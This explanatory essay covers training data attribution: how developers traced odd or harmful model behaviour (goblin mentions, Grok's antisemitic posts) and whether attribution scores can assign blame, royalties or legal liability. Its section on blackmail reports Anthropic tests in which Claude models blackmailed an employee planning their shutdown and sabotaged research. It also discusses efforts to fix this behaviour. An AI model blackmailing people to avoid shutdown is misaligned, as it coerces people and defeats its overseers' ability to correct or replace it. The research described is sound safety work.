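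The prompt alone could explain this, since a playful prompt gets playful answers. So OpenAI compared answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other answers to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for the answers that mentioned the creatures. As these mentions became more common during training with the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

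OpenAI's explanation is a feedback loop. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which happened to contain goblins, so the model wrote more of them. Some of these answers then became fine-tuning examples, which made the habit stronger. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data turned up many goblins and gremlins, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

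OpenAI measured the concentration of creature mentions in one personality, the reward's preference for them and the presence of creature words in the data. It only inferred that the reward *caused* the wider habit, since it doesn't report training the same model without that reward. Goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but this shows only that the personality's prompt had been bringing them out. GPT-5.5 is better evidence because it never had the personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, as one would expect if the habit had spread through training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction against the habit to the prompt of Codex, its coding assistant.

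An attribution method run on GPT-5.5 might well have ranked the training examples that mentioned goblins highest, and that ranking would have been correct. But a model wrote those examples because a reward favoured them, so a developer who deleted them and kept the reward would find new ones in the next batch. OpenAI removed the reward and also filtered creature words out of the training data. A reward that favoured overconfident medical advice could spread that behaviour in the same way, and the advice would be harder to notice than the goblins.

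### Blackmail and stories about AI

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which AI models faced invented ethical dilemmas. In the best-known one, a model with access to a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a summary of the company's later investigation. The full account, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considers three possible origins:

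- training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally rewarded such behaviour;
- the behaviour had generalised badly from some other part of post-training, such as training for capabilities;
- safety training had gaps, so in this situation Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves.

Kutasov and colleagues think gaps in Claude 4's safety training were largely responsible for the harmful behaviour. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. They argue that when the model faced a dramatic scenario in which it could act, it treated the prompt as the beginning of a story and continued it the way science fiction often does.

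In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that safety training had linked good behaviour to the character of Claude, although the model still misbehaved fairly often when the AI was called Claude.

They also found that a smaller model behaved better as reinforcement learning went on, which is hard to explain if the rewards encouraged blackmail. However, they used only training tasks that target harmlessness, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether capability training had contributed.

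The rest of the evidence comes from attempts to fix the behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found that a model misbehaved less after training on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, even though none of the stories were specifically about blackmail. Training on a larger mixture of such stories and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have) cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

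The fact that training on good stories reduced the blackmail does not show that bad stories caused it. The extra training might have worked just as well if the model had learned the behaviour from a faulty reward. Kutasov and colleagues also reduced the blackmail by training Claude on conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests, but this does not show that a shortage of good advice caused the blackmail.

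Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the pretraining explanation more directly in *Alignment Pretraining*, using small models unrelated to Claude. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of text, then another 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data. They trained one model on ordinary data. For another, they used a blocklist to replace text about AI and sinister non-human minds with other text. They trained two more on ordinary data plus about 1% artificial documents, which showed AIs behaving well for one model and badly for the other. The models then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. The table gives the percentage of bad choices before any post-training.

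| Pretraining data | Scenarios covered by the artificial documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI, the suspected cause, lowered bad choices by 14 percentage points on the covered scenarios, so that text did contribute. Adding good examples while keeping all the original text lowered them by 36 points. Someone who saw only the second result might have blamed text about AI for most of the bad choices, but removing it would have prevented fewer than a third of them.

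These numbers should be treated with some caution. Each scenario had two options, so guessing would score 50%, and the ordinary model did barely better. The blocklist also flagged over 9% of the pretraining data, so it caught far more than stories about rogue machines. And after identical post-training, the model given extra documents about badly behaved AI made *fewer* bad choices than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to correct in post-training.

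Experiments support the general mechanism that Kutasov and colleagues describe, but its role in Claude 4 is still an inference, because they report neither attribution scores for the blackmail nor results from a Claude model pretrained without science fiction. Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely in these tests, so this uncertainty hasn't mattered much for preventing it.

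### Instructions that nobody meant to use

In July 2025, the chatbot Grok, which its developer xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update on 7 July had accidentally brought back outdated instructions, and that these stayed live for 16 hours.

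To find the lines responsible, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see what changed. It settled on three lines. One told Grok that it wasn't afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI says these lines together made Grok echo hate speech already in a thread.

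An ablation like this is a but-for test that needs no retraining. The developer can run the same model on the same posts with one line removed, sampling several answers to allow for chance, and get a result in minutes. Of the tracing methods described here, it comes closest to changing only one thing.

It is harder to judge whether xAI's test supports its conclusion, because the statement doesn't report how often the behaviour occurred with and without each line. The company also had an obvious interest in finding a cause that it could delete. A report excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* says that the historian Angus Johnston rejected the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok and called the company's explanations "easily falsified". Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, concluded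 that Grok's training and the material it draws on had probably contributed, along with its instructions.

These accounts don't have to conflict, because the three lines could have been necessary for the harmful output without being sufficient. An instruction to match the tone of a post leads to praise of Hitler only if the post is extreme and the model will imitate it. Running the same instructions and posts through a different model would show how much depended on Grok's training, but removing lines from Grok's prompt can't show this.

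### What the scores added

Of these investigations, only the one on OLMo 2 used scores for individual examples. The scores narrowed 378,341 pairs to a set that people could sample and read, which revealed a likely fault in the grading process that had produced the pairs. The clusters also exposed a behaviour that nobody had been testing for. A judge that read the answers was about as good as the scores at choosing which pairs to delete, but someone first had to tell it to look for toxic answers that GPT-4o had preferred to refusals.

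OpenAI did not need scores because "goblin" is a rare and distinctive word. It could count mentions by personality, compare rewards for answers with and without the word, and search the fine-tuning data for it. Harmful compliance after a formatting request has no such word to search for. Anthropic and xAI mostly changed something and observed the result. This works without a ranking, but only if someone has already guessed what to change.

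The tests that take less compute can also greatly reduce the number of training examples to score. For the advice about bleach, the developer could first ask the question again without the system prompt or any retrieved pages. If the model still gives the advice, the developer can put the question to saved checkpoints from each stage of training. If the advice first appears after reinforcement learning, the reward is probably the source. If it first appears after fine-tuning, the developer has perhaps a few hundred thousand examples to rank instead of a few hundred million. This comparison can mislead when a later stage only brings out something the model learned in pretraining, because more than one stage has then contributed.

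## From contribution to responsibility

After an investigator traces the bleach advice to its sources, someone will ask who should answer for it. There is a tempting argument for letting the scores decide:

1. Attribution shows who or what contributed to a harm, and how much.
2. Those who contributed to a harm are responsible for it in proportion to their contribution.
3. Attribution can therefore allocate blame and legal liability and, when an output is valuable rather than harmful, pay.

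Suppose an author posts a comic story in which a man cleans his bath with bleach and ammonia and is delighted with the result. A data vendor scrapes the story, drops the page's "fiction" label and sells the text in a collection of household tips. A fine-tuning company buys the collection and trains an open model on it to give short, confident answers. A supermarket, the deployer, puts the model in its shopping app without testing it on questions about cleaning. A customer follows the model's advice and ends up in hospital.

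### Four parties and one score

Suppose that attribution works perfectly, which is the most favorable case for the first premise. Suppose also that, across many retraining runs, removing the story from the training data reduces the share of answers recommending the mixture from 60% to 10%.

This score measures the effect of the story, which three parties handled. The share would have fallen by the same 50 points if the author hadn't written the story, the vendor hadn't scraped it or the company hadn't bought it, so the score can't divide responsibility among them. The supermarket doesn't appear in the ranking because it supplied no training data, although it could have prevented the injury with a warning or an afternoon of testing.

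The second premise has bigger problems. The author neither chose nor foresaw the story's use as a cleaning guide. The company selected the data, decided that the model should sound confident and released it. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern's "degree of responsibility" is not a moral judgment, but they define *blame* separately, in a way that takes such differences into account. A person's degree of blame is their average degree of responsibility over all the situations they thought possible, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

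To use invented figures, if the author thought the story had a one-in-a-million chance of making a machine give dangerous advice, the author's blame is 0.000001. If the company thought its unscreened data had a one-in-20 chance of doing so, its blame is 0.05, or 50,000 times as much. Chockler and Halpern also consider using the beliefs a person *ought* to have had, so that a doctor can't escape blame by never reading about a drug's side effects. An attribution score contains no information about anyone's beliefs.

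The mismatch is even clearer when every text is harmless. Suppose there was no comic story. One guide recommends bleach for mould, another recommends ammonia for grease, and some fine-tuning examples teach the model to merge tips. If removing any of the three would prevent the advice to mix bleach and ammonia, each has the largest possible leave-one-out effect. But both guides are correct, and only the company could have seen what it was combining.

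Courts sometimes divide liability by shares. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman couldn't identify which company had made the drug her mother took during pregnancy, and the Supreme Court of California allowed her to recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. But those companies had all allegedly sold the same harmful drug, and the court used market shares to divide the damages among them, not to establish wrongdoing.

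### Contribution as evidence of carelessness

Even without the second premise, a defender of attribution can argue that contribution is evidence of what a developer knew or should have checked. Suppose the ranking for the bleach advice contains 300 pages that openly recommend the mixture, all from the vendor's collection. A simple search for "bleach" and "ammonia" would have found them, so the company would struggle to argue that it couldn't have known. If the ranking contains only unrelated, accurate cleaning tips, the company has a better defence of its data, though not of its failure to test the answers.

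An accusation of carelessness also changes the counterfactual, which becomes the model the company would have trained if it had taken reasonable care. A reasonable screen would have removed all 300 pages together, so it doesn't matter that removing any single page changes nothing. The overdetermination that makes individual scores misleading is therefore much less of a problem, and retraining on screened data would directly test whether reasonable care would have made a difference.

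Hindsight makes a page at the top of a ranked list look like an obvious hazard, but before the accident it was one page among millions. The investigator should therefore also ask how many harmless pages a filter would have flagged if it had been strict enough to catch this one.

### Crediting stages of training

Since companies often carry out different stages of a model's development, it may make more sense to score the stages than the documents. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, propose a method for this, which they call accountability attribution. Their counterfactual question is how the final model's behaviour would have changed if the updates in one stage had not occurred. Let $\gamma(x,\theta)$ measure the behaviour on input $x$, usually as the log-probability of an answer. If $\theta_K$ are the final parameters and $\theta_K(0_S)$ are those the model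 would have had if training had skipped the stage $S$, the effect of the stage is

$$\tau_S=\gamma(x,\theta_K)-\gamma\big(x,\theta_K(0_S)\big)$$

A positive effect means that the stage made the answer more likely. To avoid retraining, they estimate the effect from a record of the original run:

1. For each training step in the stage, take the change it made to the parameters and to the *velocity*, a running total of past gradients that many training algorithms use to keep moving in a consistent direction.
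2. Carry both changes forward through every later step $k$ by multiplying them by the matrix below, where $\eta_k$ is the step size, $H_k$ the Hessian, $\mu$ the share of the old velocity that survives each step, and $\lambda$ the weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero.
3. Add up the resulting parameter changes for all the steps in the stage.
4. Take the dot product with the gradient of $\gamma$ at the final parameters.

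$$M_k=\begin{pmatrix} I-\eta_k(H_k+\lambda I) & -\eta_k\mu I\\ H_k+\lambda I & \mu I\end{pmatrix}$$

The velocity can matter a lot. Suppose a model has one parameter, a Hessian of 2, a step size of 0.1 and no weight decay, and a step changes the parameter by 1 without changing the velocity. Under plain gradient descent, 51% of that change is left after three more steps. With $\mu=0.9$, only 6% is left, because the velocity keeps pushing the parameter back.

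In one demonstration, Zhang, Du and colleagues trained a small network on 100 handwritten digits with no 4s and inserted a single 4 at step 30. That step received the highest score for recognising 4s and a slightly negative score for a 9, which looks similar. In another, they gave wrong labels to 500 images in a row, and those steps received negative scores.

They then compared the scores with the results of retraining. For each of three datasets, they trained a model in three stages, each on a different kind of data, and retrained it with one stage skipped. The table gives the correlation between estimated and measured effects across test examples. DVEmb is an earlier method for individual training examples, which they adapted to stages.

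| Task | Method | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour in photos | DVEmb | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| | Stage score | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Toxic comments | DVEmb | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| | Stage score | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays | DVEmb | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| | Stage score | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

These are good results, but they don't test whether the sizes of the effects are comparable between stages, which is necessary for dividing blame 70–30 between two companies. A correlation within one stage shows that the method can identify which test examples the stage affected most, but the correlation would be the same if all the scores for that stage were ten times too large.

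A more practical test used the scores to decide which parts of training to skip. Models that judge whether a comment is toxic often rely on words for race, gender or religion. Zhang, Du and colleagues split the fine-tuning of such a model into ten stages and scored each for how much it taught the model to predict the presence of these words. Skipping the three stages with the strongest positive scores weakened that association, and skipping the two with negative scores strengthened it. A developer could use such scores to find where a bias came from, even without knowing the exact shares.

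Zhang, Du and colleagues prove an upper limit on the method's error that grows with the square of the size of a stage's updates and exponentially with the amount of training from the start of that stage until the model is finished. Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest, so its score has the weakest guarantee. The counterfactual is also odd for pretraining, because a chatbot that had skipped it could barely write. Pretraining would therefore get a large share of the credit or blame for every fluent answer, good or bad. In the running case, the developer of the base model would look more responsible for the bleach advice than the company that bought the household tips.

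They tested the method's speed on models with up to 410 million parameters, fine-tuning fewer than a million of them, and say that its use on large models is an open question. The method needs a record of the whole training run, and they derived it for a simpler training algorithm than AdamW, which developers usually use. When they spread poisoned images evenly throughout training, the scores were worse at identifying the affected batches.

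A stage is a set of parameter updates, so its score also doesn't show who chose the data, whether they had been warned about it or what a careful company would have done instead. The score doesn't cover a deployer who did no training, either. Zhang, Du and colleagues say the scores are not definitive evidence of individual fault, because a stage may reflect many earlier choices about collecting and labelling data. They also warn that a company could publish only the results that favour it.

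### Paying for contribution

Royalties are easier to justify than blame in one respect, because they don't require anyone to be at fault. If the author's text had been a good cleaning guide that helped the app attract customers, it would seem fair for the author to share in the income. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that attribution could give past and new contributors an economic position and an incentive to write what people want to know.

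Payment requires more precise numbers than debugging does. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) describes a method that learns to reproduce a slower method's *ranking*, and notes that this may lose the degree of influence. Three artists ranked in the same order could have contributed 98%, 1% and 1% of an image, or 34%, 33% and 33%. A developer looking for the most influential artist can ignore the difference, but it changes how much each artist receives if payment is proportional to contribution.

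Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, work out how an AI music company should pay creators when the scores are unreliable. The company pays creator $j$ a fixed fee $f_j$ plus a royalty at the rate $\rho_j$ on the revenue attributed to that creator's whole catalogue. Creators dislike unpredictable income, and $\alpha_j$ measures how much. The *informativeness* of the score is

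$$\mathcal I_j=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat a_j,\,a_j^*)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat a_j)}$$

where $\hat a_j$ is the measured contribution and $a_j^*$ the true one. With ordinary random error it runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect measurement. The recommended royalty rate is $\mathcal I_j/\alpha_j$, limited to between 0 and 1. If signal and noise are equally strong, $\mathcal I_j$ is 0.5, and a creator with $\alpha_j=2$ gets a royalty of 25%. If the signal is only a twentieth as strong as the noise, the royalty falls to about 2.4%, and nearly all the pay comes from the fixed fee.

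This formula assumes that matching pay to contribution is a goal in itself. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues prove that a company interested only in profit would pay just the fixed fee, because it would have to compensate creators for the risk that comes with a royalty. Even perfect attribution would therefore not be enough to make companies adopt royalties voluntarily.

The first experiment measured informativeness with an audio model that was fine-tuned on the catalogues of 22 artists and then retrained 22 times, leaving out a different artist each time. It compared the true changes from each removal on 200 generated pieces with the scores from EK-FAC and a version of TRAK for this type of model. With either method, at most one of the 22 artists had scores precise enough for a royalty to beat a fixed fee. A second experiment tested two other methods on written melodies and harmonies by 100 artists,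 and none of the artists had scores that precise. The signal would have to become 25 to 40 times stronger relative to the noise to close half of the gap to perfect attribution.

The two audio methods were about equally good at ranking, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of roughly a thousand. Some artists had positive scores under one method and negative scores under the other. If the company divided a fixed sum in proportion to the scores, the difference in scale wouldn't matter as long as it affected every artist equally. A wrong sign would still matter, because an artist who had helped could receive nothing. Some of the measured noise may come from the test itself, since each comparison used a single retrained model and a different seed might have changed the result.

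Overdetermination distorts pay even when the scores are exact. If two authors publish equally good guides and either would be enough, neither is paid under leave-one-out scores, while Shapley values split the money equally, which seems fairer. But if one author then posts eight more copies of their guide, there are ten interchangeable documents, each worth a tenth, and that author collects 90%. Counting everything by one author as a single unit, as Zhang, Jiang and colleagues do with catalogues, restores the equal split, but an author could get around this by registering under a second name.

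Some proposals avoid estimating influence. *Sovereign Context Protocol* (Panchigar, Rush and Canabarro, 2026) describes a system that logs each time an AI model retrieves a creator's work. It shares out revenue in proportion to the bytes served, giving some kinds of request more weight. If the model retrieves a 2,000-byte guide three times and a 12,000-byte guide once, the first guide's creator gets a third of the money and the second's gets two-thirds. Creators can check these sums against the log, which they can't do with an influence score. But the system pays for length and access, whether or not the text affected the answer, and it can't pay for text that a model learned from before the logging began. Panchigar and colleagues, who work for the company iSonic, tested the system's speed on about 120 pieces of content from ten synthetic creators.

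Payments have mostly been flat. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues describe blanket licences as the dominant pattern in the music industry. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies, regardless of how much each book had influenced its models. But in September 2025 the Swedish collecting society Stim introduced a licence for AI music that requires technology for tracing outputs back to human works. The results from the 22 catalogues are a reason to check the accuracy of such tools before tying much of anyone's income to them.

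### Rights to an explanation

The law may not entitle the supermarket's customer to an explanation of the shopping app's cleaning advice, which isn't the kind of decision that Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers. The article, as given on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, creates a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" only when a deployer has made a decision about a person based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as hiring and credit. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

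Where the right does apply, Article 86 requires the deployer to explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The article doesn't mention training data. A bank that refuses a loan would probably have to explain how it used the system's credit score and which facts about the applicant mattered, but those facts are inputs to the system rather than training data. The deployer also often has no access to the training set.

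The law doesn't make clear when people can start using this right. The Act generally applies from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that entered into force in July 2026 delayed many of the rules for high-risk systems, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that obligations the regulation doesn't specifically address keep their dates. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the new timetable in *Article 113* postpones parts of Chapter III, so on a plain reading the right has applied since 2 August. However, the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in Chapter III and, according to the regulation's text on EUR-Lex, apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027. A deployer could therefore argue that no system legally counts as high-risk before then.

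Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a separate right of access to their personal data. They can ask whether an organisation is processing data about them and obtain a copy. If the organisation didn't collect the data from them, they can also ask for any available information about its source. Someone whose home address appears in a chatbot's answer could use this right to ask where the developer got it. The developer could answer with a provenance record but not with an influence score. The amended AI Act leaves the GDPR's rules in place, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that proposed changes to the GDPR itself are still under negotiation.

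Article 15 also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a credit assessment, the EU's Court of Justice held that providing a complex formula isn't enough. It suggested that an organisation might explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such an explanation concerns the decision's input data, so it calls for feature attribution rather than training data attribution.

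### Causation in liability and copyright

If the customer sued for negligence, they would usually have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and failed to meet it, and that this failure probably caused the injury. In a claim against the supermarket, causation would depend on whether testing or a warning would have prevented the accident, which can be judged without the training data. In a claim against the fine-tuning company, it could depend on whether screening the data would have changed the advice. Attribution could help an expert witness answer that, but a US federal judge would first have to find the expert's method reliable, and the other side could point out that attribution methods often disagree about the same output.

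Some laws make the customer's task easier. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product and doesn't require proof of carelessness. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the damage, the claimant may only need to show that the defect or link is likely. The court then presumes it unless the defendant rebuts the presumption, which a company might want to use attribution to do. As adopted, the directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

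Copyright infringement involves a different causal question, namely whether someone *copied* the work. A company that downloads the author's story to train a model has made a copy even if the story has no effect on any output. The company may have a defence, such as fair use in the United States, but a low influence score doesn't show that it made no copy. A high score doesn't prove that an answer copies a text either, because the text can influence the answer without the answer repeating any of its protected wording. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which presents a method for image generators, warns that scores alone establish neither copying nor a right to payment.

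In November 2025, a Munich court ruled on a case that the German collecting society GEMA had brought against OpenAI. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics, because simple prompts made them reproduce the words too closely for coincidence. It held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, not the users who typed the prompts. Comparing the outputs with the lyrics was enough to show memorisation, as it often will be when a model repeats a long passage.

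Attribution might matter more when a court decides how much money is due. Under section 504(b) of the US Copyright Act, a copyright owner can recover the infringer's profits that are attributable to the infringement. The owner has to prove only the infringer's gross revenue, and the infringer must then show its expenses and how much of the profit came from other factors. An AI company could argue that one book among millions contributed almost nothing to its income, and present influence scores as evidence. Those scores would come from its own model, and the owner could reply that a near-zero score is to be expected if many similar books could have taken this one's place.

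Neither the Munich court nor the Court of Justice based its ruling on training data attribution. It is unconfirmed whether any other court or regulator has relied on it.

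## Who can run attribution and whether outsiders can trust the result

A court or regulator that wanted to use attribution would need someone to run it and a reason to trust the result. For most commercial chatbots, only the developer can run it, and the developer often has the most to lose from the result.

### What attribution needs

An outsider who wanted to trace the bleach advice would need most of the items in this table. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service. Anyone can download the parameters (the weights) of an open-weight model. A fully open model, such as OLMo, also comes with its training data.

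| Item | Use | Closed model | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Computing gradients and activations | Developer | Anyone | Anyone |
| Training data | Having examples to score | Developer | Usually the developer | Anyone |
| Checkpoints and optimiser state | Following the training run | Developer | Usually the developer | Anyone, if published |
| Recipe (data order, step sizes, seed) | Replaying or repeating the run | Developer | Developer, with parts published | Mostly anyone |

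Anyone with the weights and the model's code can compute gradients, so the table doesn't list them. Customers of a closed model get only its answers, sometimes with probabilities, and can't compute the gradients from these.

To trace a model's outputs to their sources, outsiders need its training data as well as its weights. Cheng and colleagues noted in 2024 that no leading developer published the training data of a frontier model, and that Meta didn't name its sources for Llama 3. Someone with Llama 3's weights could write a page recommending bleach and ammonia, compute its gradient and find that training on the page would make the model more likely to give that advice. That result might be accurate, but it wouldn't be evidence that Meta had trained on such a page.

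A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model has the data and records for its own stage of training but not for pretraining. A supermarket that puts the model in its app may have only the model's answers.

### Using a stand-in for the model

An outsider who has the training data but not the model can train a substitute on the same data and use it to compute the attribution scores. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, tested this with an image classifier, a music generator and GPT-2. They computed TRAK scores on different substitutes, then checked the scores by retraining the target model on 50 random subsets of the data. The last column gives the linear datamodeling score (1 is perfect, 0 is chance).

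| Target | Stand-in | Size relative to target | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 (images) | Same design | 1 | 0.32 |
| | Smaller version | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| | Tiny version | 0.015 | 0.21 |
| | ResNet-18 | 2.3 | 0.10 |
| | Plain multilayer network | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | Same design | 1 | 0.46 |
| | 3 layers | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| | 9 layers | 1.5 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 (text) | Same design | 1 | 0.17 |
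| | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| | Very small GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a similar architecture matters more than a similar size, and that an outsider who knows the architecture can guess the remaining settings without losing much. The first claim is well supported. A tiny ResNet with 1.5% of the target's parameters did twice as well as ResNet-18, which is larger than the target but has a different architecture. The second claim is less certain, because adding three layers to the music model cut the score by more than a third. The text results also have a low baseline, since even a stand-in identical to GPT-2 scored only 0.17.

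Customers of a closed model can send it questions, so Zhang and colleagues also trained the stand-ins to imitate the target's outputs, a method called distillation. This made the outputs more alike but hardly changed the attribution scores, and several got slightly worse. Two models can give the same answers and still have quite different gradients.

Scores from GPT-2 *before* fine-tuning predicted the effects of the fine-tuning data slightly better (0.18) than scores from the fine-tuned model (0.16). A developer could therefore use attribution to choose data before paying for the training run. The result is discouraging for anyone seeking accountability, because scores from a model that has never seen the examples describe what such data tends to do to models of this kind, not what another model learned from them. Zhang and colleagues point out that the test evaluates a type of model and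 a way of training it, not one particular trained model.

All of these experiments also assume the outsider has the full training set. Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption partly by pointing to new laws on training data, such as the EU's AI Act, but those laws require much less than attribution needs.

### Why developers keep the data secret

In their 2024 research, Cheng and colleagues imagined that attribution had become accurate and practical, and asked whether the public would get to use it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

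1. Public access would help authors find out whether a model had used their work, let people trace a claim to its source, speed up outside research and make developers answer for the data they collect.
2. Several of these benefits to the public are costs to the developer.
3. Attribution returns training examples, which developers have strong reasons to keep secret.
4. It's unclear whether many people outside AI research want such a tool.
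5. Developers will therefore mostly use attribution privately, and governments are highly unlikely to make them share it.

They give four reasons for the secrecy. Choosing good data improves a model, so the choice is a competitive advantage. Some of the data is licensed on terms that forbid sharing it. Some is private, such as people's chatbot conversations. And publishing the sources would invite lawsuits and requests to remove material.

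Privacy deserves more weight than the developer's fear of lawsuits, because it protects people who had no say in how the developer used their data. Withholding information to avoid lawsuits protects the developer, sometimes from the people whom disclosure would help. A rule could respect privacy and give little weight to the fear of lawsuits, for instance by letting an auditor see material that the public can't.

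Cheng and colleagues argue that the US government wouldn't want to force American companies to reveal data that would help Chinese competitors. They expect the EU to be more sympathetic to mandatory disclosure, because it puts more emphasis on citizens' rights, but think that any attempt to impose it would meet heavy legal and industry resistance. They also consider attribution too specialised to interest regulators.

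Cheng and colleagues suggest some compromises. A developer could show only results from data that is already public, such as Wikipedia, or could name the source without showing the text. Both are sensible ways to protect secrets, but the first can badly mislead people. Suppose the ten documents with the most influence on an answer come from private chat logs and the eleventh is a Wikipedia article. A system that hides private results would show the article at the top of the list, and people would take it for the main source.

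### Safety benefits and faster progress

Cheng and colleagues think attribution would do more for safety through technical work, such as finding out which data teaches a model to deceive, than through public access. They compare the potential of this work with that of mechanistic interpretability. They expect only marginal benefits from attribution's effects on society, since false information has many sources besides chatbots and attribution isn't critical to any large risk they consider.

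Cheng and colleagues also worry that attribution could increase the risks from AI by showing developers which data is most useful, so that they can build smaller and more efficient models. This would speed up the whole field, including the development of dangerous capabilities. Cheng and colleagues think this might make things somewhat worse in the short to medium term, but that the benefits for alignment will probably outweigh the harm in the long run. They raise this objection as people who care about safety. Their organisation focuses on large-scale risks from AI, as does the Future of Life Foundation, which originally commissioned their work.

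Their long-run judgement is a guess, and they more or less admit this by saying that the answer depends on how one weighs different priorities. Later work partly supports both sides. Matlin and colleagues want to use attribution to steer pretraining, which could speed up progress. Xiao and Aranguri used attribution to find and reduce harmful compliance in OLMo 2. Attribution won't speed up progress by much unless it chooses data better than simple filters do, and nobody has shown that it does at the scale of a frontier model.

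A developer that uses attribution only in-house still gets its full help in building better models, but outsiders don't have the access they need to scrutinize those models. If Cheng and colleagues are right that developers will keep attribution in-house, it will speed up AI progress without making developers more accountable to the public.

### What the law now requires

Since Cheng and colleagues did their research, the EU and California have begun to require developers to publish some information about their training data, but neither requires them to publish the data itself or to offer attribution.

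The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The details are in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary covers pretraining and post-training, but providers can leave out documents that a model only retrieves while answering. The level of detail depends on where the data came from:

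- For public datasets, the provider names and links to the large ones, meaning those that make up more than 3% of its public data of one type (such as text or images).
- For data licensed from rights holders, it states only that such licences exist and what types of data they cover.
- For private datasets from other suppliers, it gives names only if the use of the dataset is publicly known, and otherwise a general description.
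- For data it scraped from the web, it lists the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
- For users' data, it says whether it trained on them and which of its services they came from.
- For text written by other AI models, it names the models if they are on the market.

Providers don't have to disclose individual works or the exact mix of sources. They report the amount of text by ticking one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The European Commission recommends but doesn't require that providers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a domain that isn't on the list.

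The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. The Commission set 2 August 2026 for its AI Office to begin enforcement, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether the provider trained on a particular work.

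California's AB 2013, now Civil Code section 3111, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI that is publicly available in the state to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The law firm Proskauer says the contents include the sources or owners of the datasets, the general number of data points, and whether the data is licensed or contains personal information. An earlier version of the bill would have required a description of *each* dataset. Another law firm, ECJ, questions whether a developer could now comply with a list of sources that doesn't match owners to datasets, and says a single collective summary would arguably defeat the law's purpose.

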